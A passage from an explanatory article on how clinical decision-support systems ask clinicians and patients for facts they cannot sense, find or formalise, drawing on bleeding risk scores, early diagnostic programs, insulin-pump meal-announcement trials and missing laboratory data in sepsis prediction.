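# How clinical AI systems ask people for information they cannot sense, find or formalise

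## What a clinical AI is given and what it must ask a person

Clinical AI is software that uses information about a patient to produce a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation, or, in some devices, to deliver treatment directly. It includes rule-based programs, statistical risk scores, automatic controllers such as those in insulin pumps, and language models. Each works from inputs, the items of information its designers built it to use. Facts outside the inputs can still matter to the patient. Often someone nearby knows them or could find them out, but only some systems can ask that person.

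### A score with nine inputs

Emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to estimate the risk that a patient with bleeding in the upper gut will die or will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding. The score is simple enough to work out by hand. Four of its nine inputs are measurements: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure and pulse. Four are yes-or-no findings: heart failure, liver disease, fainting, and melena, the black stool that digested blood produces. The last is the patient's sex, which adds no points itself but changes how many points a given haemoglobin level adds. The total runs from 0 to 23.

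Blatchford and colleagues derived the score from more than 1,740 hospital admissions in Scotland and then tested it on 197 new patients. *Risk Score Identifies Patients with Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Walling, 2001) reports a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 32%, so the score caught nearly everyone who needed treatment but also flagged many people who did not. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. NEJM Clinician puts the risk for a patient who scores 0 at 0.5%, and American and international guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home, with any further tests done as outpatients.

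An invented example is a man who has vomited some blood. His urea nitrogen is 16 mg/dL, his systolic pressure is 118 and his pulse is 88, and he has none of the four findings. His haemoglobin is 12.6 g/dL, which adds one point for a man but none for a woman. His total score is 1, so under the guidelines he can go home. Then the doctor asks what medicines he takes, and he mentions an anticoagulant (blood thinner). These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, so the doctor has reason to reconsider sending him home.

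The score leaves out blood thinners, so two men with the same nine values get the same score whatever tablets they take. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) study whether emergency doctors draw on information that the score lacks, and they use blood thinners as their example of what a doctor might learn from the patient. They add that the drug may also be missing from the electronic record, for instance when the patient has had little previous contact with the health system. They write X for the algorithm's inputs and U for anything else that the expert can observe but the algorithm cannot, which they call private information.

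In this case the doctor thought of the question, but a system could also ask it. A query is a system's request for a specific fact or judgement, which the system then uses in its output. The user is the person who receives the query, whether a doctor, a nurse, another operator or the patient. If the score came with a tenth line about blood thinners and a rule for what to do with a "yes", that line would be a query. As things are, the question is asked only if the doctor thinks of it after seeing the 1. A doctor who stopped at the 1 would be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

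### Why a fact is absent

A fact can be absent from a system's inputs for several reasons, and the reason affects whether asking somebody will help.

One is a sensing limit, where the system's instruments cannot detect the fact reliably, in time, or at all. No instrument recorded how much blood the man lost when he vomited at home. Alur and colleagues note that doctors often cannot tell the source of the bleeding from how the patient presents, and that an endoscopy, which passes a camera into the gut, is invasive and costly, especially when done urgently. The man can say roughly how much blood he saw, but he does not know where it came from.

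Missing data is a more ordinary problem. For example, the laboratory may not have sent back a patient's urea result yet. The score already includes urea and has a rule for using it, so only this patient's current value is missing.

The blood thinner is a different case, at least for this score. It is textbook knowledge that such drugs worsen bleeding, but the score contains no rule for it. Knowledge that people could state but nobody has encoded as data or rules is called unformalised. Tacit knowledge is harder to encode because the person who uses it cannot fully put it into words. An experienced nurse may think that the man looks worse than his numbers and be unable to say what she is seeing. She could still answer if a system asked whether she was worried about him.

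These labels describe a fact in relation to a system, so they can change when the system does. If a hospital rebuilt the score with a tenth input taken from the patient's medication list, the knowledge about blood thinners would be formalised. For a patient whose list was blank, the same unknown drug would count as missing data.

### Alerts, deferrals and abstentions

Clinical systems involve people in other ways that look like asking, but a query differs because the person's answer goes back to the system and changes its output.

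An alert gives a person information but does not ask for any. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) describe the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, a program at Johns Hopkins. It monitors vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns the clinicians.

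When a system defers to a person, it hands over the whole decision. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (*Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, 2006) built a system that advised pharmacists and family doctors on patients with high blood pressure. When a patient needed more than one drug, the system left the choice of the second to the doctor and had no further part in it. The team could have encoded that choice as well, but thought that doctors and others would trust the system more readily if it left the detailed decisions to them.

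A system abstains when it gives no output and does not pass the decision to anyone else. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, did this on a small scale. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe explains that a doctor could answer any of its questions with "unknown". If the program then could not tell whether a rule's conditions held, it drew no conclusion from the rule.

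### From questioning the doctor to reading the record

The doctor typed in nearly all the information MYCIN had about a patient, and MYCIN chose what to ask as it went along. It started from a single top-level rule: if some organism needs treatment, list the possible drugs and pick the best. To check whether there was such an organism, it turned to further rules, which had conditions of their own. When it reached a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the doctor.

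Shortliffe designed MYCIN to ask the doctor for laboratory facts, such as the identity of an organism, straight away, and to try to infer them only if the doctor did not have them. When even a clinician would have to interpret the evidence, for example to decide whether an organism was a contaminant, MYCIN tried its rules first and asked the doctor only if they could not settle the question. Shortliffe hoped eventually to write enough rules that the program would never need to ask for such judgements.

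The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis, though his doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. Its 43 numbered prompts cover his age, his cultures, his spinal fluid, whether he lives in a crowded environment and whether he has burns. One calls for the doctor's opinion on whether he may have an infection at a site from which nobody has taken a specimen. The doctor could attach a certainty from 1 to 10 to an answer, or type WHY to see the reason for a question. At prompt 35 MYCIN asked whether the man had caught the meningitis in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program displayed the rule it was working on, with five conditions already met and one open. If the infection came from the hospital, the rule would count as evidence for several bacteria, with a strength of 0.75 out of 1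 for *E. coli*. The doctor answered yes, and MYCIN's recommendation covered *E. coli*.

That query is well made, and it came after 34 others, many of which asked for information already in the hospital's files. According to a note in the typescript, one prompt is a table because its items appear together in the hospital record, so the doctor was copying them from the record into the table.

INTERNIST-1 took even more work to use. Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed the program at the University of Pittsburgh for diagnosis across general internal medicine. In the session that Pople (1982) reproduces in *Internist-I transcript*, the doctor enters findings, types GO, and the program takes over. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a case typically took 60 to 90 minutes of the doctor's time.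 The doctor had to translate the case into a vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type it in, and watch the program slowly work through it.

By 1990 two of the project's own members, Miller and Masarie, had turned against this way of working. Their paper, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), gave it the name that stuck, comparing it to bringing data to an oracle and waiting for a verdict. They argued that early developers, themselves included, had built on too ambitious a model of diagnostic support, which had helped keep such systems from wide acceptance. In a later history, Miller added that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, gave doctors a set of tools that worked in seconds or a few minutes. With one of them, a doctor could enter the findings and a suspected diagnosis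 and get back, among other things, a list of unmentioned findings worth checking next. This is close to a query, except that the doctor decided whether to follow it up. The oracle criticism therefore leaves room for systems that ask, since it was aimed at a division of labour in which the doctor entered the data and the machine did the reasoning.

Guideline languages are computer languages for writing clinical guidelines that software can carry out step by step. They made asking a formal part of a program. In *PROforma*, Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996) divided all clinical work into four classes of task: plans, decisions, actions and enquiries. They defined an enquiry as a task whose aim is to obtain an item of information needed to complete a procedure or make a decision. Whoever writes the enquiry has to specify the item and how to get it. In their asthma example, staff enter the patient's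 peak flow, a measure of how fast the patient can breathe out, and the resulting severity grade determines which branch of the protocol follows. A PROforma decision also has a list of mandatory information, without which the program should not commit to an option, so the designer has to work out in advance which facts the decision depends on.

But an enquiry need not go to a person. Fox and colleagues' own examples of a method are searches of the local patient record and of a remote laboratory database. An enquiry is a query only if a person answers it, and queries became less necessary over the following decades. *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients* contrasts early standalone programs, where the user had to enter every finding, with programs connected to the health record, which can issue alerts unprompted and require less of users because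 the data are already there. Hadweh and colleagues date both the wide adoption of electronic records and the machine-learning models developed from them to the 2010s.

This spared doctors a lot of typing, but it also removed a chance for the program to learn what only the doctor knew or suspected, such as a possible infection at a site that had not been cultured. Interest in that kind of exchange has since revived. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) proposes that decision support should make missing information visible and prompt clinicians to verify selected points, though this framework has not yet been tested in trials. Language models have removed one old obstacle, because people can now answer in ordinary words instead of searching a list of 5,000 findings for the right term.

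### The argument for asking

The case for having a system ask, on a particular occasion, rests on five premises.

1. The right decision turns on a fact that is absent from the system's inputs.
2. A person within reach has the fact or can get it.
3. The system can tell that the fact is absent and that it matters.
4. The expected gain from having the answer exceeds the cost of asking.
5. The person can give the answer accurately and in a form that the system can use.

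If all five hold, the system should put the question to that person before it gives its output.

A system has sufficient information when no remaining unknown could change the right output. The opening premise is therefore stricter than it may look, because many missing facts make no difference. If the bleeding man had scored 12, the doctor would have admitted him with or without the blood thinner, so the nine inputs would have been enough to decide on admission. At a score of 1, the drug could change the decision.

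Someone who knew the fact was within reach, because the man was awake and could speak for himself. If he had arrived unconscious and alone, the fact would have been just as important, but someone would have had to find a relative or a pharmacist who knew it.

The third premise is that the system cannot detect every gap in its information. Software can detect a missing urea result because the field is empty, but the score has no field for blood thinners. All nine values are present and the total is correct, so nothing in the calculation distinguishes this patient from another who scores 1 and takes no drugs.

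The fourth compares the value of asking with the burden it imposes. The value is the expected reduction in loss from having the answer, where loss is a number for how bad the result of a decision is. It is an expectation because the system must decide whether to ask before anyone has replied, and most patients may well say no. The burden is the user's time, the interruption, and any delay to treatment. The time can range from a few seconds for a question about blood thinners to over an hour for an INTERNIST-1 consultation.

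The last premise is that the man can answer the question. He has to know that one of his tablets is a blood thinner, but he may know it only as the small pink one he takes for his heart.

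## Facts the sensors miss or detect too late

The man with the bleeding gut could say which tablets he took, but other facts about a patient come from touching, smelling or looking. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, count the lack of physical examination and sensory input among the main reasons AI will assist doctors rather than replace them over the next five to ten years. A system's instruments can fall short in four ways, and each calls for a different kind of question.

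### Four sensing limits

Some clinical findings are not measured by any device in ordinary use. For example, a doctor who suspects appendicitis presses on the belly and feels whether the muscles tighten. A program that needs this finding has to get it from somebody who has touched the patient, and that person does not always say or type it.

Sometimes a suitable sensor exists but the system does not have one. People with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin lets acids called ketones build up in the blood. Ketones can give the breath a fruity smell, which a nurse may notice. An insulin pump works from a glucose sensor and does not detect ketones. Continuous ketone monitors exist, but *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) treats connecting them to pumps as future work, since nobody has yet validated them for routine prevention of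 ketoacidosis. In the meantime, a person can do a ketone test and report the result.

A patient's general appearance is partly a sensing problem. A triage program that receives only pulse, temperature and blood pressure cannot detect that a patient is grey and sweating, though a camera could record it. Deciding that the patient looks ill also takes judgement, which a camera would not supply.

Even a sensor that is in place can give unreliable readings. A continuous glucose sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells. Its signal is noisy and stops while the user changes the sensor, which Lal and colleagues consider a particular problem just before or during a rise in glucose. If an algorithm responded to every jump in the signal, it would sometimes deliver insulin for a rise that never happened. Asking the user for a second measurement, such as a fingerprick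 test, is more useful than asking how they feel, because they cannot reliably feel the difference between 150 and 190 mg/dL.

Finally, an accurate reading can come too late to act on. A glucose sensor detects a meal only once glucose rises, and by then the insulin for that meal should already be working. The person eating knows about the meal beforehand. Researchers have studied this limit far more closely than the others, in trials where people used the same pump with and without telling it about their food.

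### Why a meal shows up too late

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* (Lakshman, Boughton and Hovorka, 2023), more than nine million people have the disease, and they need insulin for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over years, while too much can cause confusion or a seizure within hours.

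Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump in a loop. The algorithm, which runs on a phone or inside the pump, uses the sensor's readings to set the dose. The pump delivers the dose under the skin, and the next readings show the effect. According to *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024), the loop adjusts the dose every 5 to 10 minutes.

One common type of algorithm, the proportional-integral-derivative controller, shows why the loop cannot prepare for food. Let *e* be the measured glucose minus the target. In its basic form, the controller sets

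insulin rate = *a* × *e* + *b* × (*e* added up over time) + *c* × (how fast *e* is changing)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Everything on the right comes from the sensor. Suppose someone sits down to a plate of pasta with glucose steady and on target. The first and last terms are zero, and the middle one has settled at whatever covers the body's background needs. The pump therefore delivers exactly what it would deliver if the plate were empty.

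The other main type, model predictive control, forecasts glucose from past readings and the insulin already given. It can act before a rise is complete, but unless the user reports a meal, it can't forecast the resulting rise until the first sign of it appears in the readings.

A delay of a few minutes matters because insulin does not work at once. Insulin from a pump has to pass from the tissue under the skin into the blood, and Lakshman and colleagues call this slow absorption the main barrier to full automation. The algorithm cannot make up for the delay with a very large dose, because insulin acts for hours and the surplus would keep lowering glucose after the body had processed the food.

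*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the delay in 20 adolescents in Catania. At home, they each ate two test breakfasts, bread with jam and bread with cured beef, both containing about 30 g of carbohydrate. They ate each breakfast three times after announcing it to the pump and taking insulin, and three times without doing either. Two hours after the announced breakfasts, glucose had risen by an average of 30.9 mg/dL, compared with 71.5 mg/dL after the unannounced ones. By four hours, glucose was within about 5 mg/dL of its starting level in both cases. The loop brought glucose back down after the unannounced breakfasts, but only after it had peaked at an average of 226 mg/dL, compared with 182 mg/dL after the announced ones.

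Most systems therefore rely on the user's help at mealtimes. In a hybrid closed loop, the algorithm handles the background insulin, and the user announces each meal so that the pump can give a bolus, a larger dose delivered at once. The pump cannot prompt for this announcement at the right time because it cannot tell when a meal is coming. The meal screen is always available instead, and the user has to remember to open it. Lo Presti and colleagues list missed boluses and errors in estimating carbohydrate among the most common problems that clinics see.

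Insulin pump users may not need to announce small snacks, because the sensor readings may be nearly sufficient on their own. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* (Talbo, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which users of the MiniMed 780G pump ate 20 g of carbohydrate with and without announcing it, and their glucose afterwards was much the same. At 40 g or more, leaving out the announcement raised the share of time their glucose was too high by 15 to 20 percentage points.

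### Grams or a rough size

The most demanding version of the question requires the user to estimate the grams of carbohydrate in a meal. The pump divides this estimate by a personal ratio. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, for example, a 60 g meal gets 6 units.

People are not very good at estimating carbohydrates. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024), young people with diabetes took a quiz with pictures of 16 dishes. Their estimates were off by 23 g on average, and were usually too low. With the ratio above, that would be an error of more than 2 units of insulin.

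In the second version, the user gives only a rough meal size. Users of the iLet, an American system, name the meal as breakfast, lunch or dinner and say whether the carbohydrate is "usual for me", "more" or "less". They never enter grams, and the algorithm learns how much insulin each person's usual breakfast needs. According to the FDA, the US regulator, the only figure required to start the device is body weight. Nearly every trial in this field measures time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the iLet's main trial, with 326 people over 13 weeks, Kadiyala and colleagues report that users' time in range was 11 percentage points higher than that of people on their existing treatment. The trial shows that the whole device works well, but not how much glucose control is lost by asking for a rough size instead of grams, because the other group used different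 equipment.

To find that out, a trial has to keep the device the same and change only the question. Petrovski, Campbell and colleagues did this with the MiniMed 780G in 34 adolescents aged 12 to 18. For 12 weeks, one group counted grams of carbohydrate and the other chose between three amounts set for each person. Diabetes on the Net's *Simplified meal announcement for adolescents using a hybrid closed-loop system* lists these as regular, larger than normal and snack. The group that counted spent 80.3% of the time with their glucose in range, and the simplified group spent 73.5%. Both are above the usual target of 70%, and 15 participants in the simplified group chose to continue with it for another three months. MiniMed, which makes the pump, reports that counting still gave better time in range after 18 months. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, did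 not differ significantly.

SMASH had a different result. Laesser and colleagues recruited 46 people aged 12 to 20 in Bern and Zurich, and 43 finished. Participants used the CamAPS FX system for two three-month periods in random order, counting grams of carbohydrate in one and tapping a picture of a meal size in the other. The team set the sizes from each person's three-day food record. A medium meal was that person's average, and snack, small and large were 25%, 50% and 150% of it. Time in range was 69.9% with the pictures and 70.7% with counting.

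The pictures took about as many taps as entering a number, so they did not make the app quicker to use, and users were no more satisfied. Giving a less precise answer spared users arithmetic, but they still had to stop and respond at every meal.

### No question about meals

People with diabetes who wrote their own software were the first to do without meal announcements on any significant scale. Their open-source OpenAPS algorithm gives frequent small boluses when glucose starts to rise and cuts the background insulin to compensate, so more of the dose arrives early. Some users found that with the right settings they could stop telling the system about meals altogether.

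Two trials, both summarised by Lal and colleagues, have tested this with AndroidAPS, a phone version of the system. In Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a residential camp each spent three days counting carbohydrate, three days giving a rough announcement and three days announcing nothing, in random order. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions. A trial this small and short could show that the approach was feasible, but it could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

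CLOSE-IT ran for longer and under ordinary conditions. Adults aged 18 to 70 used the system with announcements for 12 weeks, then the researchers randomly assigned half to stop announcing for another 12 weeks. At the end, those who had stopped spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 69% for those who had continued. After adjustment, time in range was 2.2 percentage points lower in the group that stopped, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. These are preliminary conference figures, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

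Lal and colleagues' review, published on 19 January 2026, was already out of date in stating that no commercial system had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements. The French company Diabeloop (2026) reports that its DBLG2 system, in which announcements are optional, gained European approval in August 2025 and FDA clearance in December. On 8 January, CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval for a version that needs neither carbohydrate counting nor insulin before meals. mylife Diabetes Care (2026) introduced it in March as CamAPS Liberty, a mode that users switch on in the existing app. It is not for pregnant women or children under 13. The trade analysts at Close Concerns noted that launches would depend on local approvals, and asked for clinical and real-world results comparing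 it with the standard mode.

Neither company was quite the first. Lakshman and colleagues had already described the Inreda, a Dutch device with European approval and about 125 users in 2023. It delivers both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose and so protects against an insulin overdose. Researchers had tested this group of two-hormone systems without meal announcements.

Diabeloop reports that, across its studies, time in range fell by 3 to 6 percentage points when users announced no meals. Episodes of low glucose did not increase, and results varied a lot between individuals. In everyday use, people announced no meals on about 9% of days.

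Leaving meals unannounced reduced time in range most with a newer algorithm, MiniMed Vivera. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports a first trial in which 24 adults spent three weeks under each of three conditions. Time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they announced meals only when they felt like it. Glucose readings were dangerously low 0.2% to 0.3% of the time under all three conditions.

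### Why the results differ

One percentage point of time in range is a little over 14 minutes a day, so the losses are between a few minutes and about two hours a day.

| Trial | Change in the question | Loss of time in range | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH | Grams to personal meal sizes | 0.6 points | 9 minutes |
| MiniMed 780G | Grams to personal fixed amounts | 6.8 points | 98 minutes |
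| Pancreas4ALL | Grams to no announcement | About 2 points | About 30 minutes |
| CLOSE-IT | Announcements to none | 2.2 points | 32 minutes |
| Diabeloop, 49 adolescents | Announcements to none | 5.9 points | 85 minutes |
| MiniMed Vivera | Announcements to none | 8.5 points | 122 minutes |

A rough answer worsened glucose control more on the 780G than no answer did in CLOSE-IT, probably largely because of how good the precise answers were to begin with. Laesser and colleagues note that the 780G trial excluded anyone whose carbohydrate estimates were off by more than 20%, whereas their own participants had an average error of 51% in the picture quiz. A gram count from a skilled counter gives the pump much more information than "medium" does, but one that is often wrong by half may give it hardly any more. The Vivera result fits this pattern. Its participants were already spending about 83%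 of the time in range on their previous system, so they were giving up good answers. In CLOSE-IT the figure was about 70% before anyone stopped announcing meals.

The two trials of rough answers also differed in whether people gave them less often than carbohydrate counts. SMASH participants took about as many boluses a day with either method. In the 780G trial, the simplified group took 3.7 a day and the group that counted carbohydrates took 5.1, so part of the 6.8-point difference may come from meals that participants didn't announce. Laesser and colleagues add that the 780G had no screen for meal sizes, so participants most likely had to type in the fixed amount themselves.

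The choice of meal sizes may matter too. Laesser and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Haidar's group in which 30 adults all used the same four ranges of carbohydrate, whatever they normally ate. Time in range was 3.6 percentage points lower than with carbohydrate counting. SMASH used personal sizes, which allowed for the fact that one person's large meal is ordinary for another.

The algorithm is another factor. CamAPS FX adapts to the user and can add insulin after a meal that the bolus did not cover. In SMASH, the automatic part of the dose was higher when people used the pictures (36.4 units a day, against 33.6). The CRUMB breakfasts also suggest that the algorithm matters. After unannounced breakfasts, glucose rose by 56 mg/dL in two hours on one make of pump and by 87 mg/dL on the other. That comparison is weaker than the main result because participants kept their existing pumps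 and the two makes used different sensors.

### What a non-inferiority result means

SMASH, CLOSE-IT and Diabeloop's trial in adolescents all concluded that the easier method was non-inferior. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, called the margin. The method passes if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any loss that large. In SMASH the margin was a loss of 5 points, which Laesser and colleagues took from an international consensus on what matters clinically. The interval ran from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.1, so the easier method passed comfortably.

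A non-inferiority result rules out, with the stated confidence, an average loss bigger than the trial's margin. It does not show that two methods are equal, and its meaning depends on the size of that margin. The interval in CLOSE-IT extended to a loss of 6.2 points, which met that trial's criterion but would have failed the one in SMASH. In Diabeloop's trial, an average loss of 5.89 points counted as non-inferior, although that average is larger than the difference defined as clinically meaningful in SMASH. A user who reads only the word "non-inferior" would not learn that it can include an average loss of nearly an hour and a half a day in the target range.

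The result is also an average, so some people may lose much more. It applies only to the two methods compared. Participants in SMASH announced their meals in both periods, so the trial supports asking a simpler question on that system but did not test dropping the question.

### When the patient takes the measurements

The person wearing an insulin pump is the best source on whether they are about to eat. In an emergency department, the patient is a good source for some facts and a poor one for others. DAISY, a triage prototype developed with the hospitals of York and Scarborough, instructs patients to take their own measurements because the hospital has the instruments but the software cannot operate them. The patient therefore has to carry out a task, whereas a pump user is asked only to report information.

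Clinicians worried that this arrangement would lose non-verbal cues. A nurse taking someone's blood pressure also sees how they walked in, whether they are short of breath between words, and what colour they are, none of which is in the reading. Patients could not easily report these signs either, because people do not see their own pallor, and someone who is becoming confused may not notice. If DAISY needed those facts, it would have to ask staff, which would use up some of the time it was meant to save.

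### Can better technology remove the question?

An engineer might see all of this as a temporary problem. A better sensor would supply the missing fact, or a better controller would manage without it, and people would no longer face a lifetime of questions about their food. The insulin trials support this view. In several of them, people who stopped announcing meals spent modestly less time in range on average and did not have dangerous lows more often. Someone who forgets half their boluses has less to lose by stopping than the careful participants in the Vivera trial, and may be better off with a system that does not depend on their input.

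However, the progress so far has come mainly from better control. These systems still detect a meal from rising glucose, but they respond faster and more forcefully, in some cases with faster-acting insulin, so an unreported meal does less harm. Asking patients about meals is therefore less useful than it was, and may no longer justify the burden of answering.

Another approach is better sensing. Lakshman and colleagues mention a smartwatch application that detects eating, and the use of heart rate, skin temperature and movement to recognise exercise. A watch that detects the first mouthfuls would register a meal minutes before a glucose sensor, but a person could report the meal before starting to eat.

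Even when they don't announce meals, users of the open-source systems still have to report exercise and illness, which change how strongly insulin acts. Lal and colleagues observe that people find these reports harder to remember once they stop announcing every meal, and that the extra step may put some off exercising. In October 2026, despite the approvals earlier in the year, Isaacs (2026) still wrote in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated systems rely on announcements of meals and exercise.

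Not everyone wants these systems to stop asking about meals. A new consensus on what should count as a fully closed loop allows for people who still choose to take insulin for meals, according to HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026). In the Vivera trial, participants lost time in range when they announced no meals, and recovered about a third of that loss when they announced meals only if they wanted to.

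## Data missing from the patient's record

Unlike a glucose sensor, which produces readings all day, a blood test reaches the record only if somebody orders it, takes the sample, runs it and files the result, so programs that rely on blood tests work with many empty fields. In *SepsisLab*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a program that predicts sepsis from vital signs and laboratory tests. Between 65% and 75% of the values were missing in the three hospital datasets they used.

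### Why a field is empty

The bleeding man's urea field might be blank because nobody has tested his urea, or because a nurse read the result off a bedside machine and never typed it in. His family doctor may have measured it that morning and put the result in a letter that the program cannot read, or the laboratory may still be working on the sample. The remedy depends on the cause, which the blank field doesn't show.

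If nobody has done a test, the only way to get the result is to do it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) also count out-of-date results as missing in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, a second paper about SepsisLab.

Someone may already know the result of a test that was done but not recorded. *Diagnosis, testing, treatment, and outcomes among patients*, a study of advanced lung cancer in the United States, warns that records may leave out biomarker tests, especially negative ones. A program that treated every such blank as "not tested" would recommend tests that patients had already had.

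Other facts are recorded where the program cannot access them. *The Intego database* describes a registry of data from Flemish general practices. The registry may not capture everything that specialists and hospitals do, and it has little on over-the-counter medicines or treatments given in hospital. A blood thinner that a hospital started last week could therefore be missing from a family doctor's record.

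A pending result will arrive without further effort, so the only question is whether the decision can wait. Most laboratory results at Ohio State University's hospital come back within 30 to 60 minutes, according to Yin and colleagues. A blood culture, the standard test for the infection that causes sepsis, takes at least eight hours, which Zhang and colleagues consider too late for most patients with sepsis.

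Software can sometimes tell why data is missing. An order without a result usually means the result is pending. But no field distinguishes a test that nobody did from one that somebody did but didn't record.

### What an absent test can reveal

Doctors order most tests because they suspect a problem, so a missing test often suggests that they did not suspect one. Lactate, for example, rises when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors mostly measure it in patients who look seriously ill. In the SepsisLab data, lactate was missing about 89% of the time, and glucose 34% to 49%.

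In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) measured how closely testing follows illness in 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients by general health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that a prediction model can partly recover the pattern of testing even after another model has estimated the missing values.

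A model can learn from whether a test was ordered as well as from its result. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Among the 170 patients with an order, 47% have sepsis, compared with 2.4% of the 830 without one. A model could therefore distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it quite well, even with no lactate values.

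Suppose the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone who arrives. Having a result would no longer indicate a higher risk, but a model that had learned only this pattern would give every patient a risk of 47% when the true figure is 10%. If a shortage of test kits stopped the orders, the model would give everyone a risk of 2.4% and miss the patients with sepsis. A real model uses other inputs too, so its error would be smaller but in the same direction.

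A model whose predictions depend on what doctors do may also give them little new information. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians about the sepsis alert built into their hospital's record system, made by the American company Epic. Two said they often recognised sepsis and ordered tests and antibiotics, and only then received an alert that the patient might have it. One put the delay at three to four hours. The alert therefore came after the decision it was supposed to help with, though the interviews don't establish whether it was triggered by the orders themselves or by the data that came in with them.

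Any program that recommends tests will have the same problem. Once doctors order lactate because the software suggested it, an order no longer shows that a doctor was worried, but a model trained on older records will still treat it as if it did.

### Estimating, searching, testing or asking

The simplest way to handle a missing value is to fill in an estimate, which researchers call imputation. This is reasonable when other values nearly determine the missing one, or when no plausible error would change the decision. It is a poor choice for the bleeding man, because a typical urea for a healthy adult, about 14 mg/dL, adds nothing to his Glasgow-Blatchford score. His total would stay at 1 and he could go home. The score includes urea because digested blood raises it, so an average from healthy people is least reliable in the patients the score is for. An average from patients whom doctors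 chose to test can be too high and make a healthy person look ill.

A second option is to work out the result for every plausible value. Urea can add between 0 and 6 points, so the man's total lies between 1 and 7. He is safe to go home only at the bottom of that range, so the decision depends on his urea. If his other items had already come to 8, he would not be safe to go home whatever his urea was. Computing the range therefore shows whether the missing value is worth obtaining. Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, took this approach to sepsis at Duke University, with a model that filled in missing values and tracked their uncertainty.

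If the gap matters, searching the record is usually the easiest next step, and it avoids asking the user for something already on file. A search can find only facts that someone recorded where the program can look. If it finds no blood thinner in the medication list, the patient may still be taking one, so the program should report "not found" rather than "no".

When the search fails, the program can ask someone who may know the answer, such as the nurse who did the test or the patient who takes the tablets. If nobody knows, it can recommend a test. The recommendation also counts as a query here if the program uses the result in its output, even though the clinician has to obtain the result first. Both options take up someone's time, and a test may also cost money and delay treatment, so the program has to weigh these drawbacks against the value of the answer. It also has to detect that something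 is missing, which language models often fail to do.

A program can also withhold a prediction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels a case "indeterminate" when missing or faulty data make it too different from the cases the model was trained on. This avoids a false alarm, but the clinician cannot tell from the label alone which value would resolve the case.

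The program should not display an estimate as if it were a measurement. A doctor who sees "urea 14" among the results has no reason to order the test, and another program that reads the record will treat the number as a measurement. Anything calculated from the estimate will also fail to show its uncertainty. Yin explained in a press release, quoted by the trade magazine RT, that the uncertainty of a filled-in value can carry over into the prediction.

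### How SepsisLab ranks missing tests

Researchers at Ohio State, Northeastern University and other institutions developed SepsisLab in 2023 and 2024. It estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours, and it recommends tests that would make the estimate more certain. Yin and colleagues cite evidence that diagnosing sepsis an hour earlier may raise the chance of survival by 4%. Data are scarcest soon after admission, and in their experiments missing values were the main source of uncertainty for about the first 15 hours.

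For each missing value, one model produces a best estimate and a standard deviation, which shows how far off the estimate is likely to be. The team trained it by hiding known values and having it predict them. This method can only use tests that somebody ordered, so it cannot directly check the estimates for patients who did not have the test.

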